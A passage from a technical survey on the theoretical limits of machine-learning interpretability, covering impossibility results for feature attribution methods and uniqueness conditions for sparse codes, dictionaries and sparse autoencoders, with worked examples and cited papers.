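Attribution can still help decide what to test first. The blog post *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* objects to "explainability perfectionism", the view that nobody should rely on such methods until researchers have defined exactly what they measure. This objection is reasonable when the scores are used to make a shortlist of tests. If a token that doesn't matter gets a high score, testing it wastes a few runs of the model. A wrongly low score is more dangerous, because a tester who trusts it won't run the test that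 would expose the error.

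## Properties that no attribution method can have together

Designers can avoid the impossibility theorem for complete and linear methods by making a method that is neither. Other theorems apply no matter how a method computes its scores. They show that certain desirable properties conflict, so users have to decide which one to give up.

### Useful advice against stable advice

Someone who wants recourse needs advice that works. It also seems fair for two people in nearly the same position to get nearly the same advice.

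Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2023), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, proved that no attribution method can be both recourse sensitive and robust for every model. They assume that a person can move their input x by at most a distance δ, and is satisfied if the move brings a utility of at least τ, where utility could be, for example, the increase in the model's output. A method is recourse sensitive if its vector of scores points from x towards a satisfactory input whenever one exists within distance δ. Any such direction is acceptable, and the vector's length doesn't matter. A method is robust if its scores vary continuously with x.

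Their running example comes from van Erven's failed attempts to get a photo accepted for a Dutch railway card. A program accepts a photo if the person stands out enough from the background. Let x be the person's brightness minus the background's, and let the output be x². Suppose the user can change x by up to 1 and needs the output to rise by at least 0.5.

Raising x by 1 changes the output by 1 + 2x, which is enough if x is at least −0.25. Lowering x by 1 changes it by 1 − 2x, which is enough if x is at most 0.25. A smaller move is never enough where the full move in the same direction is not. So the score must be negative when x is below −0.25, where only lowering x can be enough, and positive when x is above 0.25, where only raising x can be.

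By the intermediate value theorem, a continuous score that goes from negative to positive must be zero somewhere in between. A score of zero gives the user no direction, even though every user in this example has a move that works. So no continuous score can be recourse sensitive.

The general theorem holds for any δ above zero and any utility that depends only on the outputs before and after the move, apart from trivial cases. For each such choice, the proof constructs a continuous model for which no attribution method has both properties. When there are many features, it places a similar one-dimensional function along a single line through the input space.

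The theorem guarantees only one input on which a method fails, and methods differ in how many others they fail on. For x², the gradient is 2x, which fails only at x = 0. Integrated gradients (IG) with a baseline of 0 scores x², which is never negative, so it gives the wrong advice to everyone with x below −0.25. Fokkema and colleagues also tested real attribution software on small pictures. For one rejected picture, the gradient methods gave every pixel a score of zero, SHAP gave every pixel a tiny negative score, and one version of LIME gave every pixel a large positive score. This version of LIME fits a linear model to the outputs on randomly masked copies of the input. None of these maps helps, because changing all pixels equally doesn't change the contrast.

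A counterfactual explanation, by contrast, finds the nearest input with a satisfactory output and recommends moving there. This always provides recourse when recourse exists, but for some models the recommendation has to change abruptly between nearby inputs. Suppose a classifier rejects every point inside a circle of radius 1 around the origin. The nearest accepted point is (1, 0) for a user at (0.01, 0) and (−1, 0) for a user at (−0.01, 0), so these almost identical users get opposite advice.

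For a classifier with no constraints on the user's moves, the points where the nearest solution is not unique have zero volume. But everyone close to such a point has a near neighbour who gets very different advice. Fokkema and colleagues think recourse should take priority when the two properties conflict.

They also prove that the conflict disappears if the set of accepted inputs is closed and convex, meaning that it includes its boundary and the straight line between any two of its points. Each input then has exactly one nearest accepted input, which moves continuously as the input moves. Suppose a lender requires an income of at least 50,000 and savings of at least 20,000. The accepted set is convex, and the advice is to make up each shortfall. If the lender instead requires only one of the two, the set is not convex. An applicant who is short by 3,000 in income and 3,100 in savings should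 raise their income, while one who is short by 3,100 in income and 3,000 in savings should raise their savings.

There is an exact condition for users who can change only one feature. For a one-feature model, leaving aside people who are already satisfied, a robust and recourse-sensitive method exists if and only if everyone with a useful move can be assigned to "raise" or "lower" so that the two groups don't touch. For the model x², every point has a useful move, so the groups must touch and no such method exists.

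The most promising way around this impossibility is to return a set of attributions instead of one. In the photo example, the set contains only "lower" below −0.25, both options from −0.25 to 0.25, and only "raise" above 0.25. A tiny change in the input can still add or remove an option at ±0.25, but it can't replace a user's only option with its opposite. Another possibility is to explain the output through more abstract features. "Increase the contrast" is good advice for everyone in the example, but it doesn't tell them how.

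### Rankings of correlated features

Attributions can also change when a developer retrains the model. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, study rankings of features by overall importance, such as the average absolute SHAP score over a dataset. They prove that three properties conflict when features are collinear, or strongly correlated:

- Faithful: if a model gives feature j a higher score than feature k, the ranking puts j above k.
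- Stable: the ranking is the same for every model that the training procedure could produce.
- Complete: the ranking decides every pair, without ties. This has nothing to do with scores that add up, so "total" is a clearer name for it here.

The proof is short. Suppose two equally good models score features j and k in opposite orders. A ranking that is both total and stable must rank one feature above the other and keep that order for both models, so it is unfaithful to one of the models.

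Such pairs of models are easy to find. Let x₁ and x₂ have variance 1 and correlation 0.9, and let the target be 1.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ plus noise. The models 2x₁ + x₂ and x₁ + 2x₂ each differ from the noiseless target by half the difference between the features. This adds a mean squared error of 0.05, less than 1% of the variance that the features explain. Yet x₁ ranks highest in the first model and x₂ in the second. More generally, if two features are statistically interchangeable, swapping their roles in any model gives an equally accurate model with the two scores exchanged.

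If x₁ and x₂ were independent, the swap would still work and the two models would be equally good, but their extra error would be 0.5, or 11% of the explained variance. Correlation matters because it keeps the extra error of lopsided models small, so training does little to rule them out. Caraker and colleagues list zero correlation as a way to avoid the theorem's conclusion, but training on finite data would still break an exact tie one way or the other.

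They also estimate how lopsided a single model can become. Gradient boosting builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors that the earlier ones left. Once the trees have used one feature, only a share 1 − ρ² of the other feature's variance is new information, where ρ is their correlation. If importance is proportional to the number of times the trees split on a feature, the ratio between the two scores is

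1 / (1 − ρ²)

For ρ = 0.9 this ratio is 1/0.19, or about 5.3, so if two features share 100 splits, the one chosen first gets about 84 and the other about 16. The ratio grows without limit as ρ approaches 1.

Measured ratios were much smaller, ranging from 1.3 to 2.5 at ρ = 0.9 depending on the depth of the trees. For trees with a single split, most of the gap is explained by the fact that one split captures only 2/π of the variance of a normally distributed feature. Multiplying ρ² by that fraction gives a ratio of 2.1, and the measured ratio was 2.0. Deeper trees fit the theory less well. At depth 6, the ratio was 1.65 at a correlation of 0.3 and rose only to 1.90 at 0.9, so most of the imbalance had some other cause. Caraker and colleagues say that the formula gives only an order of magnitude.

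However, small imbalances are enough to change a ranking. Independently trained models should disagree about the order of two interchangeable features half the time, and for one pair in a breast cancer dataset they disagreed 48% of the time. In a survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had unstable rankings.

Caraker and colleagues checked their work with Lean, a program that verifies proofs step by step. The core impossibility needs no axioms beyond the assumption that models with opposite rankings exist. The ratio also depends on formulas for the split counts, which are themselves axioms. Lean therefore confirms that the ratio follows from those counts but not that boosting produces them, and the measurements suggest that it often doesn't. Of the 305 verified theorems and lemmas, only 80 have proofs of five lines or more. The verification also exposed two inconsistencies in the original axioms.

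Their remedy, called DASH, trains many models and averages their absolute SHAP scores. In the linear example, averaging the two models gives both features the same score. When one feature really is more important on average, by an amount Δ, and the difference between the two scores varies across training runs with standard deviation σ, the recommended number of models is

2.71 · σ² / Δ²

Under a normal approximation, this leaves a 5% chance that the average puts the pair in the wrong order. If σ is 0.1, a difference of 0.05 takes 11 models and a difference of 0.005 takes 1,084. No number of models can resolve an exact tie, so the user has to report the tie and give up on a total ranking.

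Averaging also gives up faithfulness to the model in use. A tie doesn't meet Caraker and colleagues' own definition of faithful, although they describe the unfaithfulness of DASH as zero. If a bank deploys 2x₁ + x₂, that model relies on x₁ twice as much as on x₂, and a tie hides this. An auditor of the deployed model doesn't need a ranking that also fits models the bank never used. Averaging makes more sense for a researcher studying the data, or for a developer studying what the training procedure tends to produce.

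### Local fits and their neighbourhoods

Attribution methods often disagree about the same model. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) shows that eight popular methods all fit a linear model to the original one around the input x. It traces much of the disagreement to differences in the methods' neighbourhood, which is the set of changed inputs they use, and in their loss, which measures how well the linear model matches the original.

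| Method | Changed inputs | What the fit matches |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | x plus vanishingly small noise | slopes |
| SmoothGrad | x plus random noise | slopes |
| C-LIME | x plus random noise | outputs |
| Integrated gradients | points on the line from zero to x | slopes |
| Gradient times input | points on that line very close to x | slopes |
| LIME | randomly masked copies of x, weighted by closeness to x | outputs |
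| KernelSHAP | randomly masked copies of x, with Shapley weights | outputs |
| Occlusion | copies of x with one feature masked | changes in output |

The slope-matching cases follow because the mean of a set of values is the single value with the smallest average squared distance from them. For SmoothGrad, the best weights are the average gradient over the noisy copies, which is how SmoothGrad defines its scores. For IG, they are the average gradient along the line, multiplied by the input, which is the IG formula with a baseline of zero. The framework leaves out methods that modify backpropagation, such as guided backpropagation and DeepLIFT.

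Han and colleagues then prove what they call a no-free-lunch theorem. Let D be the smallest worst-case error that any linear model can achieve over all possible inputs. However well a linear explanation fits one neighbourhood, there is another where its error reaches at least D. This follows because the explanation's largest error over all inputs is at least D by definition, and a neighbourhood of the input being explained can be made large enough to include the point where that error occurs.

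For the function x² between −1 and 1, D is 0.5, which the constant 0.5 achieves. The tangent at x = 1 is the line 2x − 1, whose error is 0.01 at x = 0.9 but 4 at x = −1.

This theorem is weak because a single bad point is enough to make a neighbourhood count as bad, and that neighbourhood may lie far from any input the user cares about. The classification of methods is more useful because it lets users choose a method by deciding which changes to the input matter.

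Experiments by Han and colleagues support this. They trained neural networks on life expectancy and home loan data, then changed the features that each method ranked highest or lowest. When they set features to zero, the methods based on masking did best, along with IG and gradient times input. When they added random noise, the gradient and SmoothGrad did best. A benchmark that uses one kind of change therefore favours the methods built on the same kind.

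The theorem rules nothing out when the model is linear, because D is then zero and one explanation can be right everywhere. Han and colleagues use this case as a sanity check. For a linear model, the gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME return the model's weights, while the other five methods return each weight multiplied by the input value. They recommend the first group for continuous data. But this check suits users who want to predict the effect of a change. Someone who wants to divide up an output may prefer the weights multiplied by the inputs, which add up to the output if the model has no constant term.

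None of the eight methods covers general changes to discrete inputs, such as replacing one word with any of several others. Han and colleagues suggest that users who need to study such changes define their own neighbourhood and fit a model to it directly. For a language model, that would mean choosing the replacements and then measuring their effects.

### What smoothing can certify

A weaker kind of stability can be guaranteed, but with a trade-off. It applies to attributions that select a set of features, such as the top-scoring quarter of an image's patches, and mask the rest. If the selected features explain the prediction, restoring a few masked ones shouldn't change it, but it often does. *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing* (Xue, Alur and Wong, 2023) gives the example of a goldfish photo that an image classifier recognises from the quarter of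 the patches that SHAP ranks highest. Restoring one more patch changes the classifier's answer to "axolotl".

Their certificate guarantees that adding any r features to the selection leaves the predicted class unchanged. Checking every possible addition is infeasible, so they replace the classifier with a smoothed version. The smoothed version averages the original classifier's outputs over many random masks of the input, each of which keeps any given feature with probability λ.

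Restoring one feature can affect the original classifier only when the random mask keeps that feature, which happens with probability λ. Since each output lies between 0 and 1, the average changes by at most λ. After r additions, the top class can have lost at most λr and the runner-up can have gained at most λr. The prediction is therefore safe for any r up to

(p₁ − p₂) / 2λ

where p₁ and p₂ are the smoothed probabilities of the top two classes for the selected features alone. The proof doesn't require the features to be dropped independently. Xue and colleagues use this freedom to design a set of 64 masks that gives the exact average, so the certificate involves no sampling error.

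The certified radius is small. With λ = 1/4 and a gap of 0.8 between the two classes, the radius is 1.6, so the guarantee covers adding only one feature. Even if the model were completely confident, it would cover only two. With λ = 1/8 the maximum is four, and Xue and colleagues divided each image into 64 patches. When they searched for additions that changed the prediction, they often found none, even when they allowed up to half the input to be restored, so the certificates seem very conservative.

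Smoothing reduces accuracy, and the guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier. At λ = 1/4, the underlying network receives on average 16 of a full image's 64 patches, and four when the input is a selection of 16. Accuracy fell most for ResNet-50 and less for two transformer models. Xue and colleagues call the loss small, but *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (Jin, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by some of the same researchers, describes it as significant at small λ.

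One proposal is to measure stability on the original classifier instead of a smoothed one. The stability rate at radius r is the share of all ways to add at most r features that leave the prediction unchanged. Random sampling can estimate this rate for any model and radius. By Hoeffding's inequality, 738 samples put the estimate within 0.05 of the true rate with 95% confidence. If none of 299 sampled additions changes the prediction, the user can be 95% confident that at most 1% of all such additions would.

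This takes less computation and covers much larger additions, but it no longer guarantees stability in the worst case. The stability rate can be high even when adding a single patch changes the prediction. Jin and colleagues divided images into 196 patches and selected 49, leaving 147 that could be added. Suppose that adding one particular patch always changes the prediction and that no other patch matters. Of the 10,879 ways to add up to two patches, only 147 include the harmful one, so the stability rate is 98.6%.

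Jin and colleagues also found that mild smoothing, with λ at 0.5 or above, often raised the stability rate with little loss of accuracy, though smoothing this mild doesn't give useful worst-case certificates. The gain in stability can be explained with the unanimity games from the proof of Shapley's theorem, which split a model's output into effects that each require a particular set of features to be present. Smoothing keeps all t features of such a set with probability λᵗ, so it multiplies the effect by λᵗ. With λ = 0.5, an effect that needs two features shrinks to a quarter of its size, and one that needs ten to about a thousandth. The smoothed model is more stable because it has lost most of the interactions between features, but this also makes it less accurate if the task depends on them.

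Neither kind of certificate establishes that the selected features are the right ones. Xue and colleagues point out that selecting every feature is always stable. Their certificate for added features doesn't require the selection to produce the same class as the full image, so it could cover a selection that is consistently classified as "axolotl" when the full image is classified as "goldfish". They treat agreement between the two classes as a separate property, which a user also has to check.

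An attribution can pass both checks and still be wrong about the model. Suppose a classifier reports pneumonia only when it detects a shadow in the lungs. On a clear X-ray, it answers "healthy" for every selection of patches, so adding patches to a selection never changes the answer. An attribution that highlights only a watermark in the corner is therefore stable at every radius, even though the classifier ignores the watermark.

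## When sparse codes and dictionaries are unique

Attribution methods score features that the user already has, but a dictionary method has to find its features. This adds another way to go wrong, because two different sets of features may fit the same activations equally well. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) separates the question of whether an activation has only one sparse code when the dictionary is known from the question of whether the activations alone determine the dictionary.

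### Two codes for one activation

Let D be a dictionary of n unit-length atoms in m dimensions, where a code z produces the activation h = Dz. Suppose m = 2 and the atoms are e₁ = (1, 0), e₂ = (0, 1) and (e₁ + e₂)/√2, which points halfway between the other two. The codes (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, √2) both produce the activation (1, 1), because it equals e₁ + e₂ and also √2 times the third atom. If the atoms stood for "French", "legal" and "French contract", the first code would represent the activation as two general properties and the second as a single specific one.

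Both codes are non-negative, so the ReLU in a sparse autoencoder (SAE) would allow either. Choosing the sparsest code selects the third atom, which would be wrong if the network had combined the first two.

The spark of a dictionary is the smallest number of atoms that are linearly dependent. Here no two atoms are parallel, but the three together are dependent, so the spark is 3. In general, all k-sparse codes are unique if and only if the spark is greater than 2k.

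For the proof, suppose two different k-sparse codes z and z′ give the same activation. Then D(z − z′) = 0, and z − z′ has at most 2k non-zero entries, so some set of at most 2k atoms is linearly dependent. This is impossible if the spark exceeds 2k. Conversely, if the spark is 2k or less, some combination of at most 2k atoms equals zero. Rearranging this equation so that each side has at most k terms gives one activation with two k-sparse codes. In the example, e₁ + e₂ − √2 · (e₁ + e₂)/√2 = 0 produces the two codes for (1, 1). A spark of 3 guarantees unique codes when one feature is active, but not when two are.

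### Noise and the cost of checking

A large spark means that different codes give different activations, but the difference may be tiny. Suppose a dictionary contains the atom (1, 0) and another that is almost exactly (1, 0.001). The two are linearly independent, so codes with one active feature are unique. But one unit of the first atom and one unit of the second give activations only about 0.001 apart, so very slight noise can make it impossible to tell which atom was active.

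The restricted isometry property (RIP) limits this effect. The RIP constant of order s, written δₛ, is the smallest number for which

(1 − δₛ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δₛ)‖z‖²

holds for every s-sparse z. If two k-sparse codes both reproduce an activation to within η, their own activations are at most 2η apart. Applying the left-hand inequality to z − z′ then gives

‖z − z′‖ ≤ 2η / √(1 − δ₂ₖ)

With δ₂ₖ = 0.5 and η = 0.1, the two codes differ by at most 0.28. A small constant also makes the code easier to find. Finding the sparsest code is NP-hard in general, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP. But Tillmann and Pfetsch (2012), in *The Computational Complexity of the Restricted Isometry Property*, cite a theorem that if δ₂ₖ is below √2 − 1, or about 0.41, minimising the sum of the absolute values of the code's entries finds the sparsest code. Fast algorithms exist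 for that problem, and similar guarantees hold with noise.

Tillmann and Pfetsch also proved that it is NP-hard to compute the spark, to compute the RIP constant, or even to confirm a proposed value for that constant. For the spark, they turn a graph into a matrix with one column per edge. The matrix has a linearly dependent set of columns of a certain size exactly when the graph contains a clique, a group of points that are all connected to one another. Finding cliques is a standard NP-complete problem.

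Mutual coherence is much easier to compute. It is the largest absolute inner product between two different atoms, written μ. All k-sparse codes are unique if

μ(2k − 1) < 1

This follows from the matrix of inner products between any 2k atoms. Its diagonal entries are 1, and the absolute values of the other entries in each row add up to at most (2k − 1)μ. By Gershgorin's theorem, every eigenvalue is within (2k − 1)μ of 1. If this bound is less than 1, all the eigenvalues are positive and the atoms are linearly independent. The same argument shows that δ₂ₖ is at most (2k − 1)μ, so the coherence condition also limits the effect of noise. In the three-atom example μ is 0.71, so the condition again covers only one active feature.

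### The numbers for a small sparse autoencoder

In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) trained SAEs on 768-dimensional activations from Pythia-160M, a small language model. The SAEs had 4,096 atoms and 40 active features per activation.

In a generic dictionary of this size, any 768 atoms are linearly independent, but any 769 are dependent because there are only 768 dimensions. The spark is therefore 769, which guarantees unique codes for up to 384 active features if the activations are noiseless.

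The coherence condition covers far fewer. The matrix of all inner products, DᵀD, has n ones on its diagonal and at most m non-zero eigenvalues, which add up to n. The sum of its squared entries equals the sum of its squared eigenvalues, and that is at least n²/m. After subtracting the diagonal, the n(n − 1) remaining squares must average at least (n − m)/(m(n − 1)). The largest entry can't be below the average, so

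μ ≥ √[(n − m) / (m(n − 1))]

This is the Welch bound. With m = 768 and n = 4,096, it gives μ ≥ 0.0325, so the coherence theorem covers at most 15 active features for any dictionary of this size. Random atoms would have a coherence of about 0.19, which lowers the limit to three. Nelson and colleagues cite a 2025 finding that trained SAEs often contain pairs of nearly opposite atoms. Such pairs bring the coherence close to 1, so the theorem covers only one active feature.

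| Condition | Active features covered | Limits the effect of noise | Cost of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spark above 2k | 384, if the dictionary is generic | no | NP-hard |
| μ(2k − 1) below 1 | at most 15 | yes | about 8.4 million inner products |
| δ₂ₖ below 1 | depends on the dictionary | yes | NP-hard |

Barin-Pacela and colleagues note that random dictionaries very probably satisfy RIP if m is at least some constant times k · ln(n/k). Here k · ln(n/k) is 185, well below m = 768, but whether the condition holds depends on the constant. A standard bound for random Gaussian matrices guarantees, with 95% probability, that two codes with 10 active features differ by at most about 8η if both fit to within η. With 20 active features the factor rises above 300, and with 40 the bound gives no guarantee.

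The difficulty comes from having to cover every combination of atoms at once. Two codes with 40 active features each can involve any 80 of the 4,096 atoms, which allows more than 10¹⁶⁹ combinations. For one typical combination of 80 random atoms, the factor is only about 3, so most pairs of codes may be easy to tell apart even though no theorem guarantees this for every pair. Nelson and colleagues therefore propose an approximate RIP that covers only combinations found in the data.

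Their reconstruction errors are large compared with what these theorems allow. A standard TopK SAE had a mean squared error of 0.166 on activations scaled to length 1, so a typical error has a length of about 0.4. Even if D preserved lengths perfectly, two codes that fit this well could differ by 0.8, almost the length of the codes.

A linear probe may be unable to read a code even when the code is unique. Barin-Pacela and colleagues consider a million concepts with 100 active at once. Up to constants, non-linear recovery requires about 920 dimensions and linear recovery requires 20,000. Many language models have a few thousand dimensions, which is enough for non-linear recovery but not for linear recovery.

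### When activations determine the dictionary

Data cannot determine the order or scale of the atoms. For example, doubling an atom and halving its coefficients produces the same data. "Unique" here means unique apart from order and scale.

In the simplest case, each activation has one active feature, so it lies on one of n lines through the origin, each in the direction of one atom. One sample from each line is enough to identify the lines, because any dictionary of n atoms that fits the samples with one active feature each must have an atom on every line.

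When each activation has two active features, it lies on the plane spanned by their two atoms. Three independent atoms in three dimensions give three such planes, and each atom lies where two of them meet. Two samples from each plane do not determine the dictionary, even though two samples determine a plane, because the six samples can be paired differently. Putting a plane through each new pair usually gives three new atoms that fit every sample perfectly.

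Four samples per plane prevent this if no two of them are parallel. Any other dictionary with three atoms also has only three planes, so at least two of the four samples must lie in the same one. Those two samples determine a plane, so it must be the original plane. If all three planes are the same in both dictionaries, so are the lines where they meet, and therefore the atoms.

The general proofs follow the same steps with k-dimensional subspaces in place of planes. In 2006, Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein proved that (k + 1) · C(n, k) samples suffice, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k atoms out of n, with k + 1 samples for each combination. But Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, point out that the theorem also assumes that the rival dictionary's spark exceeds 2k and that its codes cover every combination of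 k atoms, so it excludes only rivals that meet both conditions.

Hillar and Sommer removed these assumptions. They constructed k · C(n, k)² codes that make the dictionary unique whenever its spark exceeds 2k. If the coefficients are random, k + 1 samples per combination of k atoms are enough with probability 1. The guarantee is global, so any method that reproduces all the samples exactly with n atoms and k-sparse codes has found the original dictionary. *Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) applies this theorem to TopK SAEs.

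*On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016) extends the global guarantee to noisy data. If the noise is small enough, every dictionary that fits the data to within ε has atoms within C₁ε of the original ones, where C₁ depends on the dictionary and the codes. The paper also shows that the data need not contain every combination of atoms, as long as each atom appears in the same number of combinations and no other atom appears in all of the combinations that contain it.

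If the n features are arranged in a circle and each combination consists of k neighbours, n combinations suffice. If k = √n, the features can instead be arranged in a square grid, and its rows and columns provide enough combinations with only 2k. For 4,096 features with 64 active, that is 128 combinations.

The number of samples is still far out of reach, because the proof needs more than (k − 1) · C(n, k) samples for each combination. For 4,096 atoms and 40 active features, the global theorems require these totals:

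| Theorem | Sufficient samples | With n = 4,096 and k = 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein | (k + 1) · C(n, k) | 10⁹⁸ |
| Hillar and Sommer, constructed codes | k · C(n, k)² | 4 × 10¹⁹⁴ |
| Garfinkle and Hillar, circular arrangement | n(k − 1) · C(n, k) + n | 5 × 10¹⁰¹ |

These sample counts are sufficient, but nobody has shown that they are necessary. In simulations with few features, Garfinkle and Hillar found that the conditions for their proof held with very high probability once the number of samples passed a small fraction of the theoretical requirement.

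Their theorem can also guarantee a unique dictionary when the codes are not unique. Suppose there are six atoms in five dimensions, e₁ to e₅ and v = e₁ + e₃ + e₅, arranged in a circle in that order, and each data point combines two neighbouring atoms. Codes with two active features are not always unique, because e₁ + e₃ equals v − e₅. But e₁ and e₃ are not neighbours, so no data point combines them, and the theorem still guarantees recovery of the dictionary.

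Nobody knows how many features a real network has, so an SAE may have more atoms than there are features. In Garfinkle and Hillar's theorem, each surplus atom reduces the number of features with guaranteed recovery by r − 1, where r is the number of combinations that contain each feature. In the circular arrangement r equals k, so with k = 40 each surplus atom reduces that number by 39. With 4,096 features and 105 surplus atoms, an excess of less than 3%, the theorem guarantees recovery of only one feature. In the grid, each surplus atom reduces the number by only one.

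### Features that always occur together

The condition on combinations fails if two features always occur together, and then no amount of data can separate them. Suppose every activation that contains a multiple of d₁ also contains a multiple of d₂. The part they contribute can be rewritten as

a·d₁ + b·d₂ = ½(a + b)(d₁ + d₂) + ½(a − b)(d₁ − d₂)

Replacing the atoms d₁ and d₂ with d₁ + d₂ and d₁ − d₂ gives a dictionary that fits every activation equally well and never needs more active features. Many other pairs of directions in the same plane also work.

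Requiring non-negative coefficients rules out only some of these alternatives. For example, non-negative combinations of the atoms d₁ − 0.1d₂ and d₂ − 0.1d₁ still include every non-negative combination of d₁ and d₂.

The problem also arises when the dependence goes only one way. Every text that mentions a dog mentions an animal, but some texts mention only other animals. Those texts can determine the "animal" atom, but the "dog" atom remains ambiguous, because adding any multiple of "animal" to it can be offset by changing the coefficient of "animal" in the texts about dogs. Separating two features therefore requires examples of each without the other, however many examples contain both.

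### A guarantee for a trainable objective

The global theorems describe perfect or near-perfect solutions but not how to find one. In *Sparse and spurious*, Gribonval, Jenatton and Bach (2014) analysed an objective used in practice, the squared reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty on the codes. They proved that with enough samples this objective very probably has a local minimum close to the true dictionary, even with some noise and some samples that don't fit the model at all.

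The proof uses a small sphere around the true dictionary and shows that the objective is higher everywhere on the sphere than at its centre. Because the objective is continuous, it must have a local minimum inside the sphere. Other minima, some possibly lower, may exist outside, so the result helps only if training starts near the true dictionary. The penalty generally shifts the minimum inside the sphere away from the true dictionary, but without noise this shift disappears as the penalty shrinks to zero.

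The number of samples is on the order of mn³, which is polynomial but large. Ignoring constants, this is 5 × 10¹³ for 768 dimensions and 4,096 atoms. Nelson and colleagues trained on 512 million tokens, about 100,000 times fewer.

The assumptions are also strict. Every combination of k features must be equally likely, the coefficients must be uncorrelated with random signs, and active coefficients must not be too close to zero. Language is unlikely to satisfy the first assumption, since some topics often appear together and others almost never do.

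The theorem also limits the cumulative coherence, the largest total overlap between one atom and any k others, to 1/4. By the Welch bound, this limit alone allows at most seven active features in the example. A stricter condition requires a ratio describing the coefficients to exceed 9 even with a single active feature, but that ratio can never exceed 1. With its published constants, the theorem therefore doesn't apply to any dictionary of this size, but it does cover 768 atoms at right angles with up to 12 active features. Gribonval and colleagues suspect that the limits come partly from their use of coherence and that an analysis based on RIP could allow many more active features.

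### The difficulty of finding the dictionary

Even when the data determine a dictionary, finding it may take too long. Tillmann (2014), in *On the Computational Intractability of Exact and Approximate Dictionary Learning*, proved that it is NP-hard to find the dictionary that gives a set of signals the sparsest exact codes, even when there are only as many atoms as dimensions. In that case, the dictionary is an invertible matrix D and the codes are D⁻¹ times the data, so the task is to find an invertible matrix whose product with the data has the most zeros. This problem was already known to be NP-hard. Under a slightly stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can reliably get close to the best sparsity.

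Dictionary learning remains hard when reconstruction errors are allowed. *Computational Intractability of Dictionary Learning for Sparse Representation* (2015) proves that minimising the squared error is NP-hard even with two atoms and one active feature per sample. The result covers arbitrary data, including clouds of points that don't lie on any lines, where the algorithm has to find the two lines that fit best. Without noise, samples with one active feature lie exactly on the lines defined by the atoms, which makes the atoms easy to find.

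Polynomial-time algorithms exist for data generated by a suitable dictionary. Gribonval and colleagues list several, by Spielman, Arora, Agarwal and their co-authors. The next table shows how many active features each algorithm allows, leaving out unknown constants and assuming the lowest coherence the Welch bound permits.

| Algorithm | Limit on active features | For 768 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
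| Spielman et al. | √m | 28, with only 768 atoms |
| Arora et al. | smaller of 1/(μ log m) and n^(2/5) | 5, with 4,096 atoms |
| Agarwal et al., clustering | smallest of 1/√μ, m^(1/5) and n^(1/6) | 4, with 4,096 atoms |
| Agarwal et al., clustering and refinement | smallest of 1/√μ, m^(1/9) and n^(1/8) | 2, with 4,096 atoms |

The three algorithms that allow more atoms than dimensions need at most about n² log n samples, or 140 million here, again ignoring constants, so data would not be the obstacle. But they allow far fewer than 40 active features and make further assumptions about the coefficients. Arora and co-authors require the sizes of active coefficients to be within a fixed range. The clustering algorithm of Agarwal and co-authors assumes that every active coefficient is 1 or −1 with equal probability, which rules out features that are present to different degrees.

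## When sparse autoencoders recover the true features

None of the algorithms with those recovery guarantees is a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE computes each code in a single encoder pass and learns its weights by gradient descent, so it needs separate theorems. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) derives the weights that minimise an SAE's reconstruction loss. Tang and colleagues characterise all the weights that bring an approximate version of the loss to zero. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a simplified training algorithm finds the true atoms. *Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026) studies when training the network that an SAE is supposed to explain produces activations that a dictionary method could decode.

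| Source | Main assumptions | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | Features almost never occur together; no two atoms are less than 90 degrees apart | The true dictionary minimises the loss |
| Tang and colleagues | At most one active feature per input on average; atoms barely overlap | The true dictionary has near-zero loss, but so do dictionaries with no true feature |
| Chen and colleagues | Few active features; any two rarely occur together; random atoms; a huge number of latents | A simplified training algorithm finds every atom |
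| Zhou and Klindt | A perfectly trained classifier with enough dimensions; spark above 2k | Each activation determines its sparse code, if the dictionary is known |

All four results start from sparse ground-truth features. Only Zhou and Klindt derive the linear structure of the activations instead of assuming it.

### Features that appear one at a time

Cui and colleagues study an SAE with no biases, no sparsity penalty and tied weights, so the encoder is the transposed decoder: z = σ(Dᵀh) and ĥ = Dz. They assume that no two atoms are less than 90 degrees apart and that each feature is active independently with the same probability. They prove that as this probability tends to zero, the true dictionary minimises the reconstruction loss.

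In that limit, almost every nonzero activation contains a single feature, so it is a multiple of one atom. Its inner product with that atom equals the true coefficient. The inner products with the other atoms are zero or negative, so ReLU sets them to zero and the code is exactly right.

The code can be badly wrong when features occur together. One of their examples has three atoms 120 degrees apart in a plane, like the earlier arrows for red, green and blue:

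d₁ = (0, 1),  d₂ = (√3/2, −1/2),  d₃ = (−√3/2, −1/2)

The true code is (0.7, 0.5, 0.3), which gives the activation h = (0.17, 0.3). Because the three atoms sum to zero, subtracting 0.3 from every coefficient leaves h unchanged. This gives (0.4, 0.2, 0), the sparsest non-negative code that produces h. But the inner products of h with the atoms are 0.3, 0 and −0.3, so the SAE returns (0.3, 0, 0).

The network maps (0.7, 0.5, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.2, 0) to the same activation, so no method can tell them apart from that activation alone. The further drop to (0.3, 0, 0) is the encoder's error, since a search for the sparsest non-negative code would have found (0.4, 0.2, 0). The reconstruction loss gives little sign of either problem, because the squared error is only 0.03 for the rebuilt activation, compared with 0.50 for the code.

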